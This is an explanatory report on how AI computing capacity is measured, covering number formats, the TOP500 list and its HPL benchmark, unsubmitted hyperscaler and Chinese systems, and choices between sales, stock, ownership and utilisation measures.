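# Measuring AI compute when it runs in clouds and on custom chips

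## What AI compute is and what supercomputer rankings measure

AI compute is hardware's capacity to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products, so engineers measure a machine's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. (A floating-point number is stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.) Multiplying speed by time gives the total number of operations, which is measured in FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion FLOP/s for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ operations in total.

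For some thirty years, people who wanted to know how fast the world's computing power was growing could use public rankings of supercomputers, above all the TOP500. Because of AI, much of the hardware is now in company data centres. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues compiled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers for the research organisation Epoch AI. Their paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that industry's share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Little of this company hardware appears in a ranking, and any that does is scored on a kind of arithmetic that AI rarely uses.

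### Chips, clusters and rented servers

An accelerator is a chip built to do many arithmetic operations in parallel. The usual point of reference is the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) announced as its ninth-generation data-centre GPU. Its most powerful version has 132 processing blocks, each with four "tensor cores", which are specialised circuits that multiply matrices and sum the results. The H100 is called a merchant chip because NVIDIA sells it to many buyers. A custom accelerator, such as Google's TPU, is a chip that a company designs or commissions mainly for its own data centres.

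A cluster is a group of many accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The AI company xAI had 200,000 chips in its Colossus cluster in March 2025, and Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $7 billion and that the cluster needed about 300 megawatts of power. They count a cluster as an AI supercomputer if, when it first went into operation, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time, so the threshold rises as the leading cluster's performance increases.

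Much of this hardware is for rent. A cloud instance is a virtual or physical server that a provider rents to a customer. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers servers with H100s under the name NDv5. Microsoft also built a single large machine, Eagle, from NDv5 hardware, and it ranks seventh in the June 2026 list in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Eagle is the only system in that top ten that belongs to a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centres and usually rents out part of them.

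### Number formats, and why one chip has several speeds

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. The 64-bit format, FP64, keeps about 16 decimal digits, so rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 10¹⁶. The H100 also supports two 8-bit formats. One uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 6%. The other moves one bit from the digits to the exponent, which makes it less precise but lets it cover a wider range of sizes.

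Scientific simulations often need the long format because their errors accumulate. A program that models the inside of a star, which The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture* gives as an example of something nobody can view directly, typically computes each step from the results of the previous one. Some operations, such as subtracting two nearly equal numbers, magnify any error already present. If a calculation magnifies rounding error a million times, FP64 still has about ten accurate digits, while a 16-bit format, which starts with three or four, has none left.

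Training a neural network tolerates more rounding error. It adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each estimated from a sample of the data. These estimates are already noisy, and coarse rounding adds a little more noise. Engineers keep higher precision where they need it. For example, the H100's tensor cores multiply 8-bit numbers but add the products in 16 or 32 bits, and NVIDIA's transformer engine chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer. Running a finished model (inference) can often use even fewer bits because there are no small adjustments to preserve.

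The reward for short numbers is speed. An 8-bit number takes half the storage of a 16-bit one, and the H100 can process twice as many of them in a second. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on computing hardware, lists the theoretical maximum for each format:

| Format and circuit (H100 SXM) | Dense peak, trillion operations per second | Peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, general arithmetic units | 33.5 | – |
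| FP64, tensor cores | 66.9 | – |
| FP32, general arithmetic units | 66.9 | – |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), tensor cores | 494.7 | 989.4 |
| FP16 and BF16, tensor cores | 989.4 | 1,978.9 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,978.9 | 3,957.8 |
| INT8 (8-bit integers), tensor cores | 1,978.9 | 3,957.8 |

The same chip is thus about 30 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in its best 64-bit mode. The INT8 row counts integer operations, so its correct unit is OP/s.

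The figures in the last column assume sparsity, meaning that two of every four numbers in one of the matrices are zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary "dense" calculations do not meet this condition. NVIDIA's specification sheet marks the higher values with an asterisk, and Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page states that the starred values are half as large without sparsity. Comparing a sparse figure for one chip with a dense figure for another therefore introduces a twofold error. Epoch AI's H100-equivalent, a common unit for adding up different chips, is based on the dense 8-bit speed.

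### The TOP500 and its benchmark

From 1986, before the TOP500 existed, Hans Meuer published yearly counts of the vector computers that each major manufacturer had installed, based mainly on the supercomputer seminar in Mannheim. According to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*, these counts were no longer useful by 1993, partly because the smallest and largest models differed enormously in performance. The TOP500 project therefore began to rank the 500 most powerful systems by their speed on one benchmark instead, and has published a list every June and November since.

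That benchmark is High Performance Linpack, or HPL. *HPL* (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that solves a random, dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It finds the x for which Ax = b, where A is an n × n matrix of coefficients. The program factors A into two triangular matrices, swapping rows to keep the arithmetic stable, and then finds the unknowns by substitution. For large n, this takes about ⅔n³ operations. The score is that count divided by the running time.

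Whoever runs the test may choose n, and the best results come from the largest problem that fits in memory. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests filling about 80% of it. On a machine with 4 petabytes of memory (4 × 10¹⁵ bytes), 80% holds 4 × 10¹⁴ numbers of 8 bytes each, so n can be 20 million and the work is about 5.3 × 10²¹ operations. If the run lasts 89 minutes, the score is one exaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

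The formula sets the operation count in advance, so a method that reached the answer with fewer or faster operations would inflate the score. TOP500 therefore bars fast matrix-multiplication algorithms, methods that compute in lower precision and then refine the result, and methods that imitate floating-point arithmetic with integer operations. The last two bans exclude the low-precision circuits that provide most of an AI chip's advertised speed.

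The ranking lists two speeds for each system. Rmax is the highest speed the system reached on HPL, and it determines the system's rank. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which is calculated rather than measured. For example, an old Intel processor that completes 4 operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second has an Rpeak of 6 billion FLOP/s. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has an Rmax of 1.809 exaFLOP/s, which is 64% of its Rpeak of 2.821 exaFLOP/s. Across the top ten systems of June 2026, this ratio ranges from 51% to 82%.

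Eagle's entry shows what one can and cannot learn from these columns. The list counts processor cores and the accelerators' processing blocks together, as The Next Platform (2025) notes, and gives a total of 2,073,600 for Eagle. A server with two 48-core processors and eight H100s has 2 × 48 + 8 × 132 = 1,152 of them, so 1,800 such servers would match the total exactly. If Microsoft used such servers, Eagle contains 14,400 H100s. Its Rpeak of 847 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ per second) is then 59 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and its Rmax of 561 petaFLOP/s is 39 trillion. Lockwood puts the HPL performance of listed H100 and H200 systems at 55 to 59 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which matches Eagle's Rpeak but is well above its Rmax. Dividing Eagle's Rmax by that range would give only about 10,000 chips. Neither Rpeak nor Rmax shows the 16-bit performance that an AI developer would want to know. At 16 bits,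 the 14,400 chips would have a dense peak of about 14 exaFLOP/s, 25 times Eagle's Rmax.

Entry to the TOP500 list is voluntary. An owner or manufacturer submits the system's type, site, year, field of application, processors, memory and HPL result, and the organisers check a random sample by contacting the sites. The system must be "general purpose", which TOP500 defines as able to solve a range of scientific problems. It must also remain in service for an extended period, so nobody may assemble a machine just to win a place. TOP500's description of the table allowed it to fill a gap with the result of the next smaller system that someone had measured, so not every score was a measurement of the listed machine.

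Some owners choose not to submit their systems to the TOP500 list. In November 2025, The Next Platform reported that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois were boycotting the list, even where they run HPL on their clusters for their own purposes. Absent systems can also join without warning. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, and TOP500 (2026) reports the same top ten for November.

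The list was useful for studying trends because its method stayed constant. Any machine that can solve linear equations can take part, whatever its design, and the benchmark has scaled over twelve orders of magnitude in speed, according to TOP500's *About* page. Running HPL also tests whether a system can deliver the performance claimed for it. The organisers saw many new systems that would have looked impressive on Rpeak alone but were too unstable to finish the benchmark. An analyst could therefore plot the first system, the last system or the sum of all 500 for every half-year since 1993 and fit a line. The project calls the list "an exceptionally reliable tool for forecasting developments in performance".

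That is a claim about performance on HPL, and according to the same page, politicians wrongly take a rank as valid for all applications. The order changes on a companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, which lets machines do much of the arithmetic in lower precision and still reach a 64-bit answer. El Capitan comes first on it with 16.7 exaFLOP/s, while LineShine, the leader on HPL, comes fourth with 7.9. SoftBank's CHIE-4, 21st on the main list, is 24 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL.

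### Who needs a figure, and for what

Forecasters want a ranking of AI supercomputers because the size of clusters limits the size of training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger machines. It projects that the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 9 gigawatts. The chip figure is roughly what past growth implies. The number of chips in leading clusters grew 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate 200,000 chips in March 2025 become about 2.4 million by June 2030.

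For electricity planners, the growth rate of power needs matters at least as much as today's level. In the same data, the power needs of leading clusters doubled every year. Doubling every year from Colossus's 300 megawatts leads to about 11 gigawatts by June 2030, while growing 1.8-fold a year leads to under 7. The difference equals the output of several large power stations, yet a few years of sparse data could easily be too little to tell the two growth rates apart.

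Governments use compute figures to compare countries. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States accounts for about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China for 15%, but they caution that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*, which benchmarks national computing capacity for political leaders, draws on the processing power of the 500 fastest supercomputers.

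Stanford University's AI index for countries shows how ranking data end up in such a comparison. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups. Their "infrastructure" group includes the number of supercomputers in a country and its "compute capacity", and they took both from the TOP500, with Rmax as the measure of capacity. They rescaled each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest 100:

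score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then averaged the scores within each group and combined the group averages into one index, using weights that four senior team members had set. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06 and China scored 40.17.

Because submission to the list is voluntary, a country's rescaled score may not reflect its actual capacity. Suppose the leading country's listed machines total 6,000 petaFLOP/s, the lowest country has none, and a third country has 600. The third country scores 10 out of 100 for capacity. If one of its laboratories stops submitting a machine of 300 petaFLOP/s, the score drops to 5, even though the machine is still running. If a hyperscaler opened a data centre there with 100,000 accelerators but didn't submit it, the score would not change.

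Fattorini and colleagues chose the TOP500 because they wanted public data that covered many countries and could be updated every year. But they justified the infrastructure group by citing the exponential growth of AI training runs and the advantage a country gains from superior data centres and cloud infrastructure, and Rmax is a weak proxy for either. They report that the index's 2025 release has a streamlined set of indicators, so this example applies to the 2024 edition.

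## How rankings misstate the growth of AI compute

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list are new, a record low "by a wide margin" according to TOP500 (2026). At that pace, replacing every machine on the list would take more than nine years. The 500 scores add up to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, 4.4% more than in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Two new public machines have a combined score equal to about two-thirds of that increase: HANGANG at South Korea's KISTI Supercomputing Center, with 342.6 petaFLOP/s, and Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 220.8.

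Growth of 4.4% per half-year would make about 9% a year (1.044² ≈ 1.09), but the list grew much faster in the previous half-year. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives a total of 14.99 exaFLOP/s for November 2025, so the list grew by 31% in twelve months. Almost half of that growth came from one Chinese machine, LineShine, and without it the figure would be about 16%. An analyst can therefore get annual growth of 9%, 16% or 31% from the same ranking, all far below Epoch AI's estimate that the AI-chip capacity added worldwide each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

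The organisers blame AI for the low turnover. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports their view that hyperscalers are buying so much memory and other hardware that everyone else struggles to get it. The organisers also write that growth has shifted "toward AI factories, and from capability systems to capacity systems". A capability system is built to solve one very large problem, while a capacity system handles many smaller ones. The distinction doesn't fit AI very well, because a cluster that trains a single model across 100,000 chips is a capability system. Such a cluster is missing from the list because nobody submitted it.

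Slow growth on the list accurately reflects public supercomputing if laboratories can't get hardware, but not if large machines exist and their owners don't submit them. Purchasing cycles also affect growth on the list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 new machines in November 2025, with about half the capacity of those added that June, and attributed this partly to upgrade and funding cycles. The slowdown also began before the current shortage. The article estimates that, on the list's long-run trend, the largest machine should already have had a peak of about 8 exaFLOP/s, and a place on the list should have required more than 10 petaFLOP/s. A year later, 2.857 petaFLOP/s was still enough to make the list.

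### Owners who stay out

Running HPL takes a machine away from paying customers. The timed run is short, and its length can be calculated from the problem size and speed in each entry. In the June 2026 data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), Eagle's largest problem has n = 11,796,480, which requires about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. At 561.2 petaFLOP/s, those operations take 33 minutes. LineShine's run took about four and a half hours.

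If an owner could rent out Eagle's 14,400 H100s for $2 per chip-hour, the timed run would cost about $16,000 in lost rent. Engineers also have to tune the benchmark and repeat failed attempts, and a full week of that would cost $4.8 million. That is about 1% of the price of the hardware, which would be roughly $500 million at the price per chip implied by Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Colossus. Lost rent alone therefore seems too small to explain why the largest clusters are missing from the rankings.

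Secrecy is probably a stronger motive, though this is an inference from what owners do. As Eagle's entry showed, the core count alone can reveal how many accelerators a company has connected, which competitors would like to know. Microsoft left Eagle's power and town blank. Nebius, Core42, SoftBank and NVIDIA all have systems on the list and seem to want the publicity. But Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* pointed out that the June 2025 edition had no results for the supercomputers that xAI and OpenAI use. If each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus performed as well on HPL as Eagle's do, Colossus would score about 7.8 exaFLOP/s, more than four times El Capitan's result.

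Lost rental income is an even weaker explanation for the boycotts by public centres in Illinois and China. When these centres run HPL to test their systems, they already have a result but don't submit it.

One of TOP500's rules could also limit what hyperscalers can list. To keep its statistics representative of the market, TOP500 limits systems at a vendor's own sites to 5% of that vendor's total installed performance. Eagle's entry names Microsoft Azure as both manufacturer and installation site, so the organisers evidently don't apply the limit to it. But a company that designs its own servers would depend on the organisers' discretion to list its whole fleet.

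### Eagle as a sample of a cloud

When a hyperscaler takes part, the result covers only part of its fleet at one moment. The entry for Microsoft's Eagle is dated 2023, and *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) shows the machine still in seventh place in November 2026. Cloud providers constantly add servers and rent them out in varying combinations, but the list records only fixed machines, each with a single score. Eagle has added nothing to the list's growth since it entered, however fast Microsoft has expanded.

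An old entry may describe a machine that is no longer in operation. The organisers ask readers to report entries that are no longer valid. This works well for national laboratories, because the retirement of a large public computer is news. But outsiders cannot easily find out whether 14,400 chips inside Azure still work as one system or whether Microsoft has since divided them among customers.

The organisers cite an estimate that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI, puts the world's installed total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). If the 71% share still holds, the five companies own more than 10 million H100e, and Eagle is about 0.1% of that.

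### Chips that can barely run the benchmark

HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, which chip designers have been cutting back to make room for shorter formats. NVIDIA's H100 performs 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit format (FP64). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 40 trillion for its successor, the B200, and 1.39 trillion for the B300 that followed. Google's TPUs have no native 64-bit circuits.

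As a result, the same upgrade can increase a machine's AI performance and lower its HPL score. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 at 8 bits, but its 64-bit peak is 40% lower. The drop is much larger with the B300. At Eagle's speed per chip, 74 H100s would have been enough for a place on the November 2026 list. An owner would need more than 2,000 B300s, even if they ran at their full 64-bit peak throughout the benchmark.

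Software can partly make up for the missing circuits through emulation, which breaks a 64-bit matrix multiplication into many low-precision ones and combines the results. According to TechBriefly (2026), NVIDIA's forthcoming Rubin GPUs reach 200 trillion FLOP/s of FP64 this way. That is about 140 times the B300's native FP64 speed.

TOP500's ban on emulation mentions only integer arithmetic, so its wording doesn't cover every method. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, 2026) presents a method that uses 8-bit floating-point (FP8) circuits. Such methods matter more as integer circuits shrink too. 8-bit integer speed fell from 4.5 quadrillion operations per second on the B200 to about 0.3 quadrillion on the B300. But the rules also require the counted operations to be 64-bit, so the organisers would have grounds for rejecting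 a result based on FP8.

The organisers' decision on emulation will affect the whole series. According to TechBriefly, AMD's Malaya said that emulation performs well on well-conditioned problems such as HPL, where a small error in the input causes only a small error in the answer, but starts to break down in codes for materials science and combustion. AMD has an interest in this argument because it sells chips with native FP64, but the distinction between the two kinds of problem is standard in numerical mathematics. If the organisers allowed emulation, scores could jump by a large factor without a comparable gain for the scientists who use the machines. If they continue to exclude it, clusters of the newest AI chips will score very low or not be entered.

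### China's absence and return

China stopped submitting its fastest systems to the TOP500 around 2021, after the United States had imposed trade restrictions on the Sunway centre in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* describes two machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, known outside China from papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing research. Neither ever appeared on the list. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* dates China's last new submission to 2016, but this is too early, at least for smaller systems. Processors from the Chinese company Hygon entered the ranking in November 2018, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю,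 но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

The gap affects past lists as well as current ones. Dongarra told Chik in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys". China still had more systems on the list than any other country at that time because its older entries remained, although its newest machines were absent.

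Then LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026. It uses Chinese-designed processors without separate accelerators. Hardware development began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), and the list gives 2025 as the machine's year. The June 2026 total therefore jumped when China disclosed the machine, some time after building it. Tom's Hardware suggests that China disclosed it because the project reportedly had no public funding, which made publicity less politically risky, and used no Western parts that the United States could cut off in response.

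Chinese computing now appears to have collapsed if we count systems on the TOP500 list, but to have leapt ahead in the first half of 2026 if we add up their performance. China had 40 systems on the list in November 2025 and 18 a year later, which put it seventh among countries and regions, while the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Small old machines drop off as the entry threshold rises, and nothing replaces them without new submissions. But one Chinese system, LineShine, provides 11% of the whole list's performance.

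The other large machines have not returned since LineShine's debut, and the organisers reported no other big system from China in November. CTyun HPC, a smaller Chinese newcomer, is more relevant to AI. It is a cloud platform that China Telecom runs with accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX, but one entry is not enough to infer the size of China's AI clouds.

### Credit to the host country

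The list assigns each machine to the country where it is installed, but rented computing can serve customers anywhere. Maximus-02, 18th on the June 2026 list, belongs to Core42, a cloud company from Abu Dhabi. The machine is in Buffalo, New York, so its 156 petaFLOP/s count towards the American total. If a laboratory in the Emirates rented the whole machine, the Emirates' total would not change. Eagle's entry gives only a country as its location.

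The list assigns each machine to its host country, which suits some questions but not others. Planners need the host country to see where chips draw electricity, and governments need it to see which machines their laws can reach. Someone comparing countries' ability to develop AI needs to know who uses the machines, which the list doesn't record. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* divides each country's share of the list's performance by its share of world GDP. This ratio rises when a foreign company builds a cluster in the country, even if no local researcher ever uses it.

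### The whole list in H100s

Dividing the list's total by Eagle's 39 trillion FLOP/s per chip converts it into H100s, which can be compared with the stock of AI chips. The per-chip figure is based on a count of 14,400 chips, which the benchmark's problem size supports. A matrix with n = 11,796,480 takes up 1.11 petabytes at 8 bytes per number, so it would just fit in the 1.15 petabytes of memory on 14,400 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

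The same method works for other machines in the data file. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same 132 processing blocks. The counts below assume two processors and eight accelerators per server (four accelerators in MareNostrum 5), and in every case the core total divides into a whole number of servers.

| Machine | Accelerators, from core count | Rmax, petaFLOP/s | Rmax per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Rmax as share of Rpeak |
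|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 14,400 H100 | 561.2 | 39.0 | 66% |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC | 4,480 H100 | 175.3 | 39.1 | 70% |
| ISEG2 | 4,992 H200 | 202.4 | 40.5 | 60% |
| ABCI 3.0 | 3,328 H200 | 145.1 | 43.6 | 80% |
| Maximus-02 | 5,120 H200 | 156.1 | 30.5 | 45% |

At Eagle's 39 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is typical of this group, the list's total of 19.57 exaFLOP/s equals about 500,000 H100s. The total would equal 640,000 H100s at the lowest value in the table, and about 330,000 at 59 trillion, the top of Lockwood's range for listed systems.

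Epoch AI's figure for the world's stock is at least thirty times as large as the central estimate, taking 15 million H100e as a lower bound. News reports differ on what the figure covers. Tom's Hardware writes that the installed total exceeds 15 million H100e. ITPro, also citing Epoch, attributes 15.8 million to the largest known AI data centres, of which Epoch tracks 96. If ITPro is right, the world total must be higher, because many chips are in smaller or unknown sites.

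The 500,000 figure is based on measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic and includes machines without accelerators, while the 15 million figure is based on theoretical peak speed at 8 bits. Converting a machine from one basis to the other can considerably raise or lower its estimated size. Lux's HPL score equals that of about 5,700 of Eagle's H100s, but its 8-bit peak of 20 exaFLOP/s equals about 10,100 H100e. LineShine falls from 56,000 to about 20,000 because its processors gain less from shorter number formats.

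Lux, which its owners designed largely for AI, has a ratio of 8-bit speed to HPL score of about 90 to 1. If every machine on the list had that ratio, which is a generous assumption, the list's 8-bit peak would be roughly 1,800 exaFLOP/s, or about 900,000 H100e. This rough upper limit is 6% of 15 million. The two largest sites in Epoch's data, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, have a combined 2.1 million, according to ITPro. The limit would not hold for a list full of B300s, because their 64-bit scores would be close to zero, but such machines are unlikely to get on the list.

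The ratio of thirty is imprecise, but even a large error in the conversion would not change the conclusion that the list covers only a small part of AI compute. The list can therefore misstate growth as well as size. If it holds 6% of the stock or less, the rest could double without any change in the list's total.

### LineShine and Lux

A machine's rank on the list is a weak indicator of how it ranks for AI work, even among machines that take part. LineShine is first and Lux is 14th, and LineShine is ten times as fast as Lux on HPL.

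| | LineShine | Lux |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, measured | 2,198 petaFLOP/s | 221 petaFLOP/s |
| 64-bit peak | 2,736 petaFLOP/s | 317 petaFLOP/s |
| 16-bit peak | 11 exaFLOP/s | about 10 exaFLOP/s (inferred) |
| 8-bit peak | 40 exaOP/s, integer | 20 exaFLOP/s, floating-point |

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, or OLCF, publishes Lux's peak speeds at 64, 8 and 4 bits. The 16-bit value in the table assumes that Lux's AMD chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. LineShine's 16-bit and 8-bit figures come from Dongarra's report.

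Lux and LineShine have about the same theoretical peak speed at 16 bits. Lux's figure of 20 exaFLOP/s is about two and a half times the 7.92 exaFLOP/s that LineShine achieved on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, but the two figures aren't comparable as measures of AI speed. Lux's figure is a theoretical peak at 8 bits, whereas LineShine's is a measured result that relied on 16-bit arithmetic.

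At 8 bits, the comparison depends on the task. Dongarra's list of the formats that LineShine's processors support includes 8-bit integers but no 8-bit floating-point format. Companies that train models in 8 bits generally use floating-point numbers, because these cover a wider range of sizes. For training, the relevant figures are therefore probably LineShine's 11 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits and Lux's 20 at 8 bits. For running a finished model in 8-bit integer arithmetic, LineShine has twice Lux's peak. These peaks don't show how much either machine would sustain on a real model.

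Tom's Hardware concludes from LineShine's fourth place on HPL-MxP that it is "not a world-leading AI training machine". The conclusion is right, but the machine's size is better evidence for it than its rank. Its 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000 H100s, while Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

### Whether another benchmark would help

HPL-MxP partly solves the problem with number formats by crediting machines for their speed in short formats. Its rules, written when the benchmark was called HPL-AI, require the method to match HPL's triangular factorisation and credit it with the same ⅔n³ operations. At the end, the program checks how closely the answer satisfies the original equations, and the run is invalid if the scaled error is more than 16 times the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic.

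Training a neural network has no such final step. The rules also don't fix the short format, so one owner may use 16 bits and another 8. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives each leading machine's speed-up over HPL, which is also easy to misread. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, is 11.5 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, while LineShine is only 3.6 times as fast. But LineShine's 16-bit peak is just four times its 64-bit peak, so it could hardly have done better with 16-bit arithmetic. A large speed-up can simply mean that a machine is slow at 64 bits, and the ratio could become enormous for machines built with B300s.

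The larger problem is that HPL-MxP, like HPL, is voluntary, so a company that doesn't want to reveal the size of its cluster can skip both. The leading score, El Capitan's 16.7 exaFLOP/s, is presumably a fraction of what the largest AI clusters could reach, since 200,000 H100s would have a 16-bit peak of about 200 exaFLOP/s.

The MLPerf training benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is much closer to the actual work. It measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality, so it includes the effects of memory, network and software that a matrix calculation can miss. Companies that sell chips or cloud services use it to show how fast their products are, and they choose how many chips to enter. If a provider owns 100,000 accelerators and enters 1,000, the result measures only the performance of those 1,000.

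Training times also can't be added up the way HPL scores can. If one system finishes in ten minutes and another in twenty, an analyst can't calculate their combined capacity without knowing how well the task scales. MLPerf therefore helps analysts convert a known number of chips into useful work, but they need another source to find out how many chips exist.

### What the list still does well

The TOP500 remains the best long-term record of 64-bit scientific computing at public institutions. Dongarra introduced the first version of its benchmark in 1979, according to OLCF (2021), and results from 1993 and 2026 use the same unit. All five machines above one exaFLOP/s on HPL belong to public centres in China, the United States and Germany. Allowing for machines whose owners don't submit results, growth in the list's total performance is a reasonable guide to how fast such centres are adding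 capacity for simulation.

The scores are also measured, so they reflect differences that specification sheets don't show. Lux reached 70% of its 64-bit peak, while the five H100 and H200 systems in the table above ranged from 45% to 80% of theirs. Rpeak itself is an unreliable basis for comparison because owners evidently calculate it with different clock speeds. It comes to 55 trillion FLOP/s per chip for ABCI 3.0 and 68 trillion for ISEG2, although both use H200s.

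Some entries also list the machine's power draw, which companies rarely publish for their AI clusters. ISEG2 drew 5.3 megawatts for its 4,992 chips, or 1.06 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the system. ABCI 3.0 drew 1.08 kilowatts per chip, and MareNostrum 5 drew 0.93. An analyst who knows how much power an AI data centre's computing equipment draws can use these values to check an estimate of how many chips of the same generation it contains.

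## Choosing the quantity and the unit

Anyone estimating AI compute has to define the quantity before collecting data. "The world's AI compute" can mean the chips sold last year, the chips delivered so far or the chips running today. Each can be expressed in several units, and two careful analysts' estimates can differ several-fold just because they chose different quantities or units.

### Sales and stock

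Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the AI chips sold in 2025 at over 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) and the cumulative total at about 20 million. Sales are the right quantity for questions about supply, such as whether factories deliver more computing power each year, but how much training and inference the world could run at once depends on the installed stock. One year's sales would leave out all earlier purchases, which make up a third of the stock if it tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates.

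The two quantities also grow at different rates. In the same estimate, the compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is 1, it is 3 at the end of 2025, so 2 units were added in 2025 and 2 ÷ 2.7 = 0.74 in 2024. That leaves 0.26 at the end of 2023, so the stock grew 3.8-fold in 2024. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the rate Epoch gives for quarterly sales, 5 more units are added and the stock grows 2.7-fold. The stock's growth would then slow from 3.8-fold to 3-fold to 2.7-fold even though chip production kept rising, because the early growth started from a very small stock. Slower growth in the stock is therefore not enough to show that production is faltering.

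A stock figure also needs a date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the total of more than 15 million in January, but Epoch's data on NVIDIA's revenue ended in October 2025. One more quarter of sales could explain most of the gap between 15 and 20 million. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware was still comparing the TOP500 with 15 million. On the assumptions above, the stock reaches about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, so the list's share of world compute is about a third of what that comparison suggests. These totals are cumulative sales, and Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips.

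### Delivered, installed or running

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online. That count suits an official who wants to know how many chips have reached a country. A grid operator needs the number of chips running, because a chip in a warehouse draws no power.

The difference between the delivered stock of chips and the running stock is large when the stock grows quickly. If the stock grows 2.7-fold a year, it grows 28% a quarter, so a three-month delay between delivery and operation makes the delivered stock 28% larger than the running stock. A six-month delay makes it 64% larger.

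Companies often don't specify which quantity they are reporting. In February 2026, Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean delivered or operational. Epoch AI thinks "operational" is more likely, because Amazon also called the chips fully subscribed. It suggests allowing perhaps 10% for the timing.

### Owner, location or user

Questions about electricity and jurisdiction depend on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to count compute by location, and reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) instead assigns chips to the companies that bought them, which suits questions about investment and about who can decide how to use the hardware.

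Counting chips by owner does not show who uses them to develop models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a ranking by ownership would put two of the leading developers near the bottom. It would also overstate Google DeepMind's compute, because Google rents out much of what it owns or uses it elsewhere in the company.

### Peak speed or work done

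Peak speed measures what hardware could do, and work done measures what it did:

work (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in real work. If ten thousand H100s each sustain 400 trillion FLOP/s, they are running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, and an estimate of a training run's size based on peak speed would be 2.5 times too large. Using work done to measure capacity leads to the opposite mistake, because a cluster that was idle last month would count as zero even though its owner could start a training run on it tomorrow.

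Measuring work done also requires conventions for counting operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which covers the training compute of individual models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and gives 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same weight. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations can therefore report up to twice the training compute from the same chips in the same time.

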